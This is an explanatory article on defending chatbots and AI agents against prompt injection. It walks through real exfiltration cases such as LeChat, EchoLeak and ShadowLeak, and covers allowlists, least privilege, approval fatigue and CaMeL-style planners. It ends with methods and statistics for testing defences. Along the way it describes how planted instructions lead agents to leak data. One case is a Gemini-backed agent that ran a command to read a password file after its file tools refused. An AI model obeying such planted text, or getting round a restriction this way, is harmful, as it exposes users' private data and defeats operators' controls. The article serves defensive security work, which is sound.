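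Developers have measured a real decrease in successful attacks. GPT-6 Astra withstands attacks that worked on its predecessors, both in OpenAI's tests and in an outside test. But the measured rates apply to the attacks in those tests, and TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages don't measure the probability of a breach in a real product. Even a very low success rate leaves an attacker with a chance if they can easily make many attempts. If someone sent the same email to 5,000 employees, and each employee's assistant had a 0.21 per cent chance of obeying it, about ten assistants would be expected to obey. The number could be higher, because 0.21 per cent is an average over good and bad attacks, and the attacker would choose the best email available.

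Neither side has much direct evidence about the unreadable prompts of 2024. David C's argument covers them in principle, since a computed prompt is a sequence of tokens like any other text. Most of the published rates are for attacks that people or language models wrote. StruQ tested computed attacks separately and claimed less for its method against them than against human-written ones.

The two sides recommend similar measures. OpenAI intends to keep using layered safeguards and real-time monitoring alongside its training, and David C accepts that marking and training reduce the risk. They differ over how much an operator can entrust to a model because attacks on it rarely succeed. David C advises operators to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to rely more on ordinary software that limits what the system can do. He suggests that an application that can't tolerate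 the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. The library could tolerate an occasional unwanted mention of lemon cake, but a company whose assistant can read every employee's mail may not be able to accept even ten successful attacks in 5,000.

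## Limiting what an obeyed instruction can do

Mistral fixed LeChat in September 2024 by changing the chat window, without changing the model. Fu and colleagues reported their attack on 9 September. Mistral's team replied promptly, rated the flaw as medium severity, and on 13 September stopped the window from loading images from outside servers. The model could still obey Alice's gibberish and write an image address containing her phone number, but her browser would no longer contact that address. She would see an image placeholder, and her details would stay in the conversation. Fu and colleagues confirmed that the fix worked.

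Mistral's *Changelog* credits two of the researchers and notes that users had to paste the prompt and supply the personal data themselves. Mistral added that the attack had affected no user, but did not explain how it knew. It could not have seen stolen details go from a user's browser straight to the attacker's server, though it could have searched any replies it had stored for suspicious image addresses.

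ChatGLM's team took much longer. Fu and colleagues first contacted the team on 18 September and tried several channels before it replied on 18 October that it had begun work on the problem. On 21 October, Fu and colleagues still listed the flaw as open. ChatGLM also told WIRED that it took security very seriously but did not comment on this flaw, according to Black Hat MEA's *An AI prompt that extracts personal data from chatbots*. Zhipu does not seem to have announced a fix since, so anyone who relies on its chatbot should check whether the chat window still loads outside images.

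Mistral needed only four days for its repair because it did not have to teach a model to recognise attacks. The repair works equally well against attacks written in gibberish, invisible characters or plain English. Screening and training can't do this because both depend on how the attack is worded.

### Images, links and previews

Blocking outside images limits a chatbot only slightly. It can no longer show a photograph from a museum's website, but it can still describe the photograph and name the page. Willison thinks all chat interfaces should block outside images, as Mistral did.

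Many makers have been slow to do so. Johann Rehberger reported the same leak to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023, according to his article on Embrace The Red, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Microsoft blocked it in Bing Chat that May. OpenAI's first measures, that December, left out some of its products, including the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS. *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data*, by the security firm PromptArmor, describes the leak in HuggingChat. PromptArmor reported it on 1 December 2025 and published its findings after getting no response.

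An operator that wants to keep showing external images can have its own server fetch them. This proxy hides the user's IP address from the attacker. But if it requests the full URL, it also sends the attacker any private data in that URL, such as a phone number, so it protects that data only if it refuses to fetch some URLs.

If images are blocked, an attacker can instead tell the model to produce a link and hope that the user clicks it. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon dealt with this in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer turning web addresses into links. Without links, users have to copy an address by hand to check a source.

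Messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack automatically fetch a preview of any link in a message, which sends the same request as a click would. If a user talks to an AI agent through one of these apps, data placed in a link can leak as soon as the agent's reply arrives. PromptArmor found that the agent OpenClaw was exposed in this way by default when people used it through Telegram. An operator that has secured its own chat window therefore also needs to remove links or turn off previews wherever else its chatbot appears.

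A chatbot's tools usually run on the provider's servers, where rules for the user's browser have no effect. In an attack called ShadowLeak, researchers sent an email with hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that reads many sources and writes a report. The agent looked up private data in the inbox, then opened an attacker's web address that contained the data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might not have recorded the request, because it came from OpenAI's servers. OpenAI learned of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. There is no evidence that anyone used it against the public.

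### Lists of trusted domains

Most operators don't want to block every outside address, so they list the domains that the chatbot may contact. For the chat window, they usually do this with a Content-Security-Policy, a set of rules that a website sends to the browser along with the page. The browser refuses to load images from any domain the rules don't allow.

A list of allowed domains goes out of date. Salesforce's policy for its agent product, AgentForce, still allowed a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers at Noma Security registered the domain, planted an instruction in a form for sales enquiries, and received customers' email addresses on their server. A list can also include an unsafe domain from the start. The default list in Google's programming tool Antigravity included a public service where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it. Willison collects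 both cases in *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*.

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, got data out through a domain that was neither expired nor open to the public. The security firm Aim Security found it in January 2025. An outsider sends an employee an email. Later, when the employee asks Copilot a question about their work, Copilot retrieves the email together with internal documents and follows the instructions in it. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace how the attack got past one safeguard after another:

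- Microsoft's injection classifier let the email through because it read like a request to the human recipient and did not mention an AI.
- A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
- The Content-Security-Policy blocked images from unknown domains but allowed Microsoft Teams. One Teams service would fetch any outside address that it received, so it passed the request on to the attacker with the data still in it.

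The employee didn't have to click anything. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Microsoft trusted Teams because it owned the service, but an operator who keeps a list of trusted domains has to know whether any page or service on them will forward a request. That is hard to establish for a large domain. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives the same reason for not relying on trusted domains, since many legitimate websites have pages that redirect visitors elsewhere.

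Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world prompt injection exploit that needed no click, but two years earlier Rehberger had reported that ChatGPT and Bing Chat could leak data through images that loaded automatically. EchoLeak was worse than those leaks mainly because Copilot could read a company's internal files.

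### Checking the whole address

A stricter rule checks the complete address, not just the domain. In 2024, ChatGPT would open an address only if that exact address appeared in the prompt, so the model could not add a phone number to the end. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (Schwartzman, 2024) describes an attack that got around this rule with a long text for the user to paste. The text contained several complete addresses, one for each age group, and an instruction to open the one that fitted. The address ChatGPT opened revealed the user's age group, although ChatGPT had added nothing to it.

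Anthropic introduced a similar rule for Claude's web tool in September 2025. Claude could open addresses from the user's message, from search results or from pages it had already fetched, but not ones it had made up. The July 2026 attack, which used a page of alphabetical links to extract a user's name and employer, exploited the same weakness as Schwartzman's.

OpenAI's current check, which it described in January 2026, looks up an address in an index of the public web. A crawler builds the index without access to anyone's conversations. The agent may open an address if that exact address is in the index, because it existed independently of the conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Otherwise the agent has to try a different site, or the user gets a warning that the link may include information from the conversation. The address that LeChat wrote for Alice, with her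 name and phone number, would have failed this check.

The safeguard also affects harmless addresses that the crawler hasn't seen, such as a page published an hour ago or a private booking link. OpenAI is aware that frequent warnings lead people to click without thinking.

An attacker can still get information from the choice between indexed addresses. Rehberger points out that anyone with a fairly large website already has enough indexed pages to assign one to each letter and digit. If an agent may open k addresses and has N to choose from each time, the most it can reveal through its choices is

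leak in bits = k × log₂ N

With 36 pages, each request carries one letter or digit (about 5.2 bits), so a ten-digit phone number takes ten requests. A limit of three requests would protect most of the number. But an attacker with 1,000 indexed pages could obtain three digits per request, and the same limit would protect only the last digit. Rehberger suggests that the agent should also refuse to open the same address twice in a session. This would make the attack more awkward, but ChatGPT already had such a limit in 2024, and Schwartzman got past it by using a separate set of addresses for each digit.

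OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode, a stricter ChatGPT setting for people who are likely targets. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network, and it may not display images. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns users that search results may be old or missing. A planted instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer. Most users don't need the setting, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approves of the setting because it is enforced by fixed rules, which an attacker's text can't change as it might change a model's behaviour. He also infers that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from getting data out.

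### Keeping private data and strangers' text apart

Willison calls the combination of private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". These are the first three points in the exposure check for a chatbot. He usually recommends blocking the way to send data out, because it is the easiest of the three to remove without making the chatbot much less useful.

Another option is to keep private data away from sessions that read strangers' text. The library could run two assistants. One would search the web but have no data about the borrower, and the other would see the borrower's account but read only the library's own records. Neither could reserve all the books that a web page recommends, because that task needs both the page and the account. Microsoft reportedly made a similar tradeoff after EchoLeak, when it added options to keep Copilot from using outside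 emails in certain contexts. Reddy and Gujral accept that Copilot may then miss something relevant.

Text from strangers often reaches an assistant through systems that look internal. Many companies, for example, use software that turns customers' emails into tickets for their programmers. Researchers at Zenity Labs put an encoded instruction in such a ticket and had Cursor, a programming assistant, read it. At least sometimes, Cursor decoded the instruction, looked for a secret key in the company's code and sent it to an outside address. Cursor's maker called this a known issue and advised users to connect only to sources with trusted content. Willison thinks this advice is hard to follow because attackers have so many ways to get their instructions to an assistant.

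Private data can also turn up in a session that seems to contain none, if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations. Schwartzman recommends that users turn the memory feature off or regularly delete sensitive entries.

Separation could not have helped Alice, because she had put her cover letter and the stranger's prompt in the same message, and the chatbot needed the letter to do what she wanted.

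### Giving tools less power

Least privilege is a general rule of computer security that gives each program only the access its task requires. An assistant that summarises mail needs to read messages but not to send or delete them. If it has only read access and obeys a planted instruction to delete the inbox, the mail system blocks the deletion.

A restriction has to cover every tool that could perform the restricted action. Antigravity's file tools refused to open files on a project's exclusion list, including one that held passwords for cloud services. In a test by PromptArmor, a hidden instruction on a web page made the agent look for those passwords. When the file tools refused, the Gemini model behind the agent ran a command to read the file instead. Willison advises assuming that such an agent will leak any password it can reach, and giving it only passwords for test accounts with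 strict spending limits.

A tool that the task requires can also carry data out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that blocks everything not explicitly allowed. If the agent's job includes sending email, a planted instruction can get it to put private data into a believable email. Cato Networks demonstrated a similar attack with Atlassian's support ticket software. An outsider submitted a ticket containing a planted instruction. When an employee had an AI assistant process the ticket, the assistant put internal data into a reply on the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

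Restrictions make an agent less useful. In 2024 Meta's chatbot could search only a fixed set of websites and use only one outside service, the calculator and reference site WolframAlpha. Because of this loss of usefulness, Fu and colleagues doubt that such limits are a good long-term answer. *INFUSE* (2026) tested Progent, which sets rules for each of an agent's tools. On three of the four models with usefulness scores, Progent lowered the score by 64 to 75 per cent and brought no measurable gain in security. These results are for a version that the INFUSE researchers adapted to command-line agents. A single command can do almost anything on a command line, which may be why it was hard to permit the useful commands and block the rest.

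### When the user has to approve

Asking the user first seems sensible for actions that are sometimes right and sometimes harmful, such as sending an email. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes how ChatGPT does this for some web addresses. If opening an address would send a third party something ChatGPT learned in the conversation, the software either shows the user that information and asks for approval, or blocks the address and tells the agent to find another way.

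Approval is a weak safeguard when the software asks for it often. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users agreed 97 per cent of the time. Most of these requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people weren't paying attention. The blog Hyrax describes an Anthropic test in which people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

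A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic published the comparison when it made the classifier the default for most of its plans, so it had a reason to make manual approval look bad. Commands designed to get past the classifier would also lower its rate. But unlike the people, the classifier did not get worse during a session.

Careful users can make mistakes too if they can't see what they are approving. In Rehberger's attack on Microsoft Copilot, invisible characters hid inbox data in a link that looked ordinary, and the user had to decide whether to click it. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, according to *Trust No AI*. That year, ChatGPT displayed a small box with the address it had opened, but by then the data had already been sent.

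An approval box is more useful if it appears before the request, names the destination, and lists the data in readable form, including anything invisible or encoded. Even a box like this wouldn't have exposed Schwartzman's attack, because each of his addresses looked the same for everyone in an age group and contained nothing the user had typed.

The request for confirmation also has to come from the software, because a planted instruction can tell the model not to ask. Brave's researchers tested this on Fellou, a browser with a built-in AI agent, using a page that told the agent to skip confirmation. The agent opened Gmail and sent the title of a recent email to an outside address. Models sometimes ask on their own initiative, which is welcome, but an operator can't enforce it. In tests for *Learning to Inject* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for clarification so consistently that it disrupted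 the test software, which was designed for a model that acts at once.

Users may pay more attention if an agent asks them fewer, larger questions. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them before it starts work, compared with 3 per cent of single requests. They may read plans more closely, or they may disagree more often about how to do a job. A plan also has a security advantage if the agent makes it before reading anything written by a stranger.

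### Planning before reading

An ordinary agent reads the result of each step before it decides on the next one, so a sentence on a web page can change what it does. Willison proposed in 2023 to divide the work between two models, one that plans and acts and one that reads strangers' text. Debenedetti and colleagues developed the idea into a full design called CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, describes how it works:

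1. A planning model reads the user's request, and nothing else, and writes a plan in the form of a short computer program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When a step requires reading a page or an email, a second model extracts the information. This model is in quarantine, meaning that it can't call tools or give the planner instructions.
4. The interpreter stores the information with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it.
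5. Before each tool call, a set of rules checks the tool, the information going into it and the tags, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a borrower asks the library's assistant to email the café's Sunday opening hours to her sister. The planner writes a program that fetches the café's page, has the quarantined model extract the hours, and emails them to the sister. If the page contains a hidden instruction to forward the borrower's address book, the quarantined model may well obey it, but it can only return some text in place of the hours. The sister gets a strange email, but the address book isn't forwarded because no step in the program opens it.

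CaMeL therefore guarantees, through the structure of its software, that text from a tool can't add a step to the plan, whether the text is plain English or gibberish. Dividing the work doesn't stop a stranger from changing the information used in a planned step, such as the address an email goes to, so CaMeL relies on its tags and rules to catch such changes.

Tests on AgentDojo's simulated tasks support the design. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure than spotlighting and two other simple defences, at a "comparatively modest utility cost". *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another design, DRIFT, with automatically generated attacks, and few of them succeeded.

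False information is a weak point, because a planted text can present a wrong fact instead of an instruction. For instance, it can imitate the layout of the data so that the quarantined model extracts the wrong value. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), such attacks succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time against an agent with no defence, 25.0 per cent with CaMeL's division into two models, and 23.1 per cent with the tags and rules as well. The tags made little difference, perhaps because a rule can check where a value came from but not whether it is true. A much simpler defence based on randomisation reduced the rate to 28.7 per cent, and the agent still completed 83.3 per cent of its ordinary tasks.

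CaMeL is also poorly suited to tasks whose steps depend on untrusted text. If a tenant asks an assistant to do whatever the landlord's latest email requires, the planner can't write the program without reading the email. *Learning to Inject* criticizes designs of this kind more generally for giving up the flexibility that makes agents useful. Operators can work around this limitation by asking the user whenever a stranger's text would influence a decision, as one such design does, but that brings back approval fatigue. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) argues that researchers should judge these designs by autonomy as well as by the number of tasks they complete, and proposes a planner designed for both.

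Other successors extend what CaMeL can check. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan against the rules before running it. An operator could, for example, forbid any email to an outsider after a step that opens a personnel file. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* deals with systems in which several agents pass work to each other. An instruction planted in a database might first reach the agent that searches the database and then reach the coordinating agent through the first agent's answer, so both agents have to treat it as untrusted text.

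An operator who builds a system similar to CaMeL can't assume that it will perform like the original. *INFUSE* tested a simplified version in its command-line agents. Permissions depended only on the user's request, and nothing the agent read could change them. This version barely changed how often attacks succeeded. It lacked CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model, and the researchers caution that the result does not apply to every version of the design.

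### Alice's letter with a planner

Suppose Alice uses an assistant built like CaMeL and asks it to adapt her cover letter to a job advertisement on the web. An attacker has put the gibberish prompt into the advertisement. The planner receives only her request. It writes a program that fetches the advertisement, has the quarantined model list the requirements and then revise the letter to match them, and displays the result.

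The gibberish reaches the quarantined model in the second step. If the model copies it into the list of requirements, the model receives it again in the third step, along with Alice's letter. The model might then obey it and, without calling a tool or changing the plan, return an image address containing her phone number instead of the revised letter. The program's last step displays whatever the model returns, and a chat window that loads outside images would send the phone number to the attacker.

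A rule can prevent this if it covers the answer as well as the tools. The tag on Alice's letter could record that only Alice may read it, and the software would then refuse to display an address that sends part of the letter to another server. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* had to extend CaMeL's rules to cover the final answer, so an operator cannot assume this protection is in place.

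In the original case, Alice pasted the gibberish herself, so it is part of the user's request, the only text the planner trusts. The planner may write a program that extracts her personal details and puts them into an image address, and the interpreter will run it as if she had asked for it. The tags may not help either, because her details and the attacker's address both came from her message. A rule that lets users send their own data to an address they have supplied would allow the image. AgentDojo plants its attacks in tool outputs, so CaMeL's results on it don't cover this case.

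OpenAI's address check has a similar exception. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT treats any address in a user's message as safe for the rest of the session. The prompt for LeChat contained only the beginning of an address, so the version with Alice's details added would not have matched it. A pasted prompt that lists complete addresses to choose from, like Schwartzman's, might still leak a little information.

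Schwartzman suggests that a chatbot could refuse to open links whenever the message contains pasted text. This would inconvenience someone who pastes the address of an advertisement and wants the chatbot to read it, but it is less drastic than treating everything pasted as data. Combined with Mistral's block on outside images, it would have prevented Alice's phone number from leaving the conversation even if the model had fully obeyed the gibberish.

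## Testing a chatbot and judging the result

An operator can check a block on outside images in a minute by displaying a reply that contains such an image and watching whether the browser requests it. Measuring how well a screening program or a trained model works takes much longer, because each stops some attacks and misses others. The test has to cover the whole chatbot, and the operator has to know how far to trust a good result.

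### Setting up the test

The tester starts by writing down what the attacker wants, where the attacker can put text, and what the attacker knows. For the library, one entry might describe a stranger who wants a borrower's phone number, can post a book review, and can read the public help pages but not the system prompt. With the goal written down, the tester can tell whether each attempt succeeded. The tester takes the other entries from the list of routes by which text reaches the chatbot, including pasted prompts like Alice's, where the attacker's text arrives as the user's own message.

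To avoid exposing a real person's data, the tester should open an account for an invented borrower, whose phone number appears nowhere else, and set up a web server to stand in for the attacker's. If the number appears in the server's log, the chatbot has leaked private data. The tester should also search the log for the number in Base64 or split across several requests. An attack like Schwartzman's, which leaks information through the choice between complete addresses, needs a separate address for each possible answer.

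Testers should send their attempts through the same page that customers use. Fu and colleagues' gibberish prompt A extracted personal details from GLM-4-9B running on their own machines but none from the live ChatGLM, so a test of the model alone would have overstated the danger. Such a test can also understate the danger, for instance if the product strips out the page code that would have shown the model that a sentence was hidden.

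The operator's instructions can affect the result more than the choice of model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 11 models on MirrorDojo, a version of AgentDojo that runs in the company's own agent software. An attack with fixed wording succeeded against Inkling 1T in 43.4 per cent of attempts. After Reflection AI added a short policy telling the model to treat tool outputs as data, the rate fell to 1.1 per cent. Results from a test that omits the operator's system prompt therefore may not apply to the chatbot people actually use.

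A chatbot that reads from many sources needs to be tested on each one. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that lists an agent's tools and writes ordinary-looking requests, such as one to check the unread mail, that make the agent fetch text from a particular source and quote it. When the program finds a planted instruction, it temporarily blocks that path and looks for others. It records both the source and the tool, because two tools may read the same mailbox but only one may pass on the hidden text. An operator can run a simple version by hand, planting a harmless sentence in each source and asking the chatbot about it.

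### Running the attempts

For each route, the tester plants the same instruction in readable form and in all four concealed forms: hidden by layout, in invisible characters, encoded, and as optimised gibberish. The readable version is a control. If it works and the white text doesn't, something probably removed the white text before the model read it. If both fail, the model or another safeguard may have resisted the instruction itself, and the test reveals little about concealment. The tester has to generate the gibberish by running a search on the closest available open-weight relative of the chatbot's model. The prompts published in 2024 are a poor substitute because Fu and colleagues computed them for models the chatbots no longer use.

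An attempt counts as a success only if the marker data reaches the tester's server or the forbidden action goes through. Testers can also usefully record whether the text reached the model, whether the model wrote the address, and whether the chat window loaded it. If a chatbot writes the address in half of all runs but the chat window never loads it, a later change to the chat window could let the attack succeed.

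A tester needs to run each attack several times in fresh conversations, because the chatbot picks tokens partly at random. After their competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, and many failed against the same model they had worked on before. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that an attack doesn't work.

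The tester also has to measure how well the chatbot does its ordinary job with the safeguards on, because a chatbot that does nothing resists every attack. On MirrorDyn, Reflection AI's second set of simulated tasks, the attack succeeded against Nemotron 3 Ultra only 4.6 per cent of the time, but the model completed only 21.7 per cent of the tasks when nobody attacked it. The ordinary tasks should include messages that a safeguard might damage, such as a question in Tamil, a garbled error message and a how-to guide. The test should also include many ordinary tasks. MirrorDyn has 60, so when GLM-5.3's score fell by five percentage points under the new policy, the difference was three tasks, which could easily be chance.

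The tester has to repeat all this after every change to the model, the system prompt, the tools or the chat window. The tester can save every successful attack and run it again on the next version, which quickly shows whether an old flaw has come back. But the saved attacks can't show whether the new version resists attacks nobody has tried yet.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A static test sends the same attack texts to every system. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and revises the text until it gets through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to try to break 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

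They used four families of attack: gradient-guided search, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites the text, and people. More than 500 people took part, in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the methods they thought most likely to work. These are the results of the automated attacks:

| Defence | Approach | Attack success rate |
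|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a computed text to the prompt | 98% |
| StruQ | Training | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| ProtectAI | Classifier | 90% |
| Prompt Guard | Classifier | 94% |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | 90% |
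| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input makes a model forget a secret | above 80% |
| MELON | Repeats the run without the user's request and compares tool calls | 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, while the other defences target prompt injection. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy at the task the attacker substituted for the user's, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other figures.

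Static tests had given a very different picture. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against spotlighting. The developers of Meta SecAlign had reported 2 per cent, and Nasr and colleagues measured 5 per cent when they ran a fixed attack themselves. For the defences they tested on AgentDojo, they also give results by model:

| Model | Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
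|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting | 76% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 54% | 0% | 49% |

Judged by the fixed attack alone, GPT-5 Mini seemed to need no defence, but the search succeeded against it in three quarters of the scenarios. When the search succeeded against the undefended models, it was usually quick, taking a median of 13 tries for Gemini and 58 for GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard was the most resistant of the four classifiers on Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it on.

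The table also shows that "above 95%" doesn't hold for every model. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompting don't make a system more robust. The results for Gemini fit this conclusion, but on GPT-5 Mini spotlighting cut the search's success from 75 to 47 per cent, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance with about 80 scenarios. The researchers believe that a larger budget would have raised the rates for GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

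Knowing the defence helps an attacker. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached a 76 per cent success rate without information about how the defence worked, and 95 per cent with full knowledge of it. In the second case, it soon found texts that asked the model to behave differently if it was only summarising a file, which is what MELON has the model do in its second run. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system. Operators may be reluctant to do this, but if testers have to guess, the test mostly measures how well the defences were kept secret.

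People and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. However, this compares a crowd with a single search of up to 800 tries. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search. A company that hires one good tester should therefore not expect the crowd's result, and would probably find more flaws by also running an automated search.

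Automated attacks can also mislead testers about whether they succeeded. In an attack on StruQ, the program earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, although this showed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all successful attacks by hand. A server log containing a marker phone number is much less likely to mislead a tester than a score.

The study covers defences from 2024 and 2025 and gives the attacker plenty of computing power. Few people who plant instructions on web pages would go to that much effort, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks. They left out designs such as CaMeL, which plan their actions before reading untrusted text, because the study's attacks were certain to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. For the other defences, a low attack success rate in a static test should be treated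 as very weak evidence of security. A developer who claims stronger protection should be able to show that a capable attacker tried to break the defence and failed.

### How much of the test should be gibberish

Nearly all the successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues print are readable. They typically present the attacker's action as a step that company policy requires before the assistant can do what the user asked. One tells the assistant to delete a file as part of logging a calendar change. Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods, the kind used to create the prompts for LeChat and ChatGLM, unreliable for language models and used them on only one defence, RPO. Gradient attacks succeeded against it 96 per cent of the time, slightly less often than reinforcement learning attacks.

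Together with Hofer and colleagues' results, in which readable injections beat computed ones with fewer resources, the competition results suggest that an attacker trying to get past a model or a classifier will usually start with a plausible sentence. A tester with limited time should do the same. The competition results don't show that gibberish is weak, because language models and people wrote most of the attacks, and neither is likely to produce a string like Alice's. The competition also awarded points for short texts.

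Gibberish prompts deserve more weight in testing when a person sees the text before the chatbot does. In these experiments, no user read the planted texts before the agent did, so the attacker gained nothing by hiding their purpose. When users paste a prompt into the chatbot themselves, the attacker uses gibberish to hide its purpose from them, so a test of pasted prompts that included no unreadable ones would leave out the known attack. Gibberish also deserves more weight if the chatbot's model is closely related to an open-weight model, or if the chatbot's main safeguard is a classifier trained on readable English.

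For web pages and emails, a few computed prompts are probably enough, mainly to check that the perplexity filter works on a long page as well as on the prompt alone. Encoded and invisible text are easy to produce without a search, so there is little reason to leave them out of any test. The automated search in Nasr and colleagues' study tried encodings, misspellings and several languages without being instructed to.

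### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a tester makes 98 attempts, the number of general conversations in the trials on LeChat, and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁹⁸. The highest rate that would still produce it at least one time in twenty is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/98) = 0.030

If all 98 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

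This limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Reflection AI makes the same point about its own zero success rates, which come from 949 attempts with a single fixed message. The fixed attack had a zero success rate against GPT-5 Mini, but the search had a 75 per cent success rate. Running one attack 98 times in the same conversation is even weaker evidence, because testers learn almost nothing from it about other conversations.

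A low rate can also add up. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

If an injection succeeds in 3 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who has seen no success in 98 attempts can't rule out a success rate that high.

Real attempts are not independent in this way. In a Gray Swan benchmark reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. The formula would predict 38 per cent with ten attempts and 99 per cent with 100. As in the tests of Opus 4.6, some scenarios were probably much harder than others. When difficulty varies like this, using the average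 success rate in the formula will overstate the danger of repeated attempts, unless the attacker learns from each failure.

It is better to measure directly both how often a single attempt succeeds and how often an attacker succeeds after many attempts. In Gray Swan's tests of Reflection AI's model Beam, an automated attacker called Shade had up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Any one attempt rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios. An operator who saw only the single-attempt result would think the model much safer than one who saw only the result after many attempts.

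### Public tests and competitions in 2026

Published rates can help an operator choose a model, provided that the operator checks what kind of attacker produced them. These are the main public results from 2026 with enough detail to compare:

| Test | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MirrorDojo, 11 open-weight models | One fixed message, 949 attempts per model | 0 to 43.4% of attempts |
| Shade, on Beam | Automated and adaptive, up to 200 attempts per scenario | Few attempts succeeded, but most scenarios were breakable |
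| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 13 models | 464 people | 0.5 to 8.5% of attempts |

MirrorDojo includes GLM-5.3 from Zhipu, the maker of ChatGLM. The fixed attack succeeded against it in one in 949 attempts (0.1 per cent), and never on MirrorDyn. This is encouraging for users of Zhipu's models, but the test was static and used readable text. The attack succeeded more often against Beam, the model from the company that ran the test, at 3.1 per cent. None of the 11 models came from Mistral. Shade's results don't support a ranking, because Gray Swan trained that attacker against Claude models and replayed recorded tasks that may not suit other models.

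In the Arena, run by Gray Swan, attackers broke between 13 of the 37 scenarios (Claude Opus 4.5) and all 37 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady rate against every model, so a longer competition would have produced more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped with the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that tests have to keep changing because real attackers tailor their methods to each target and defence.

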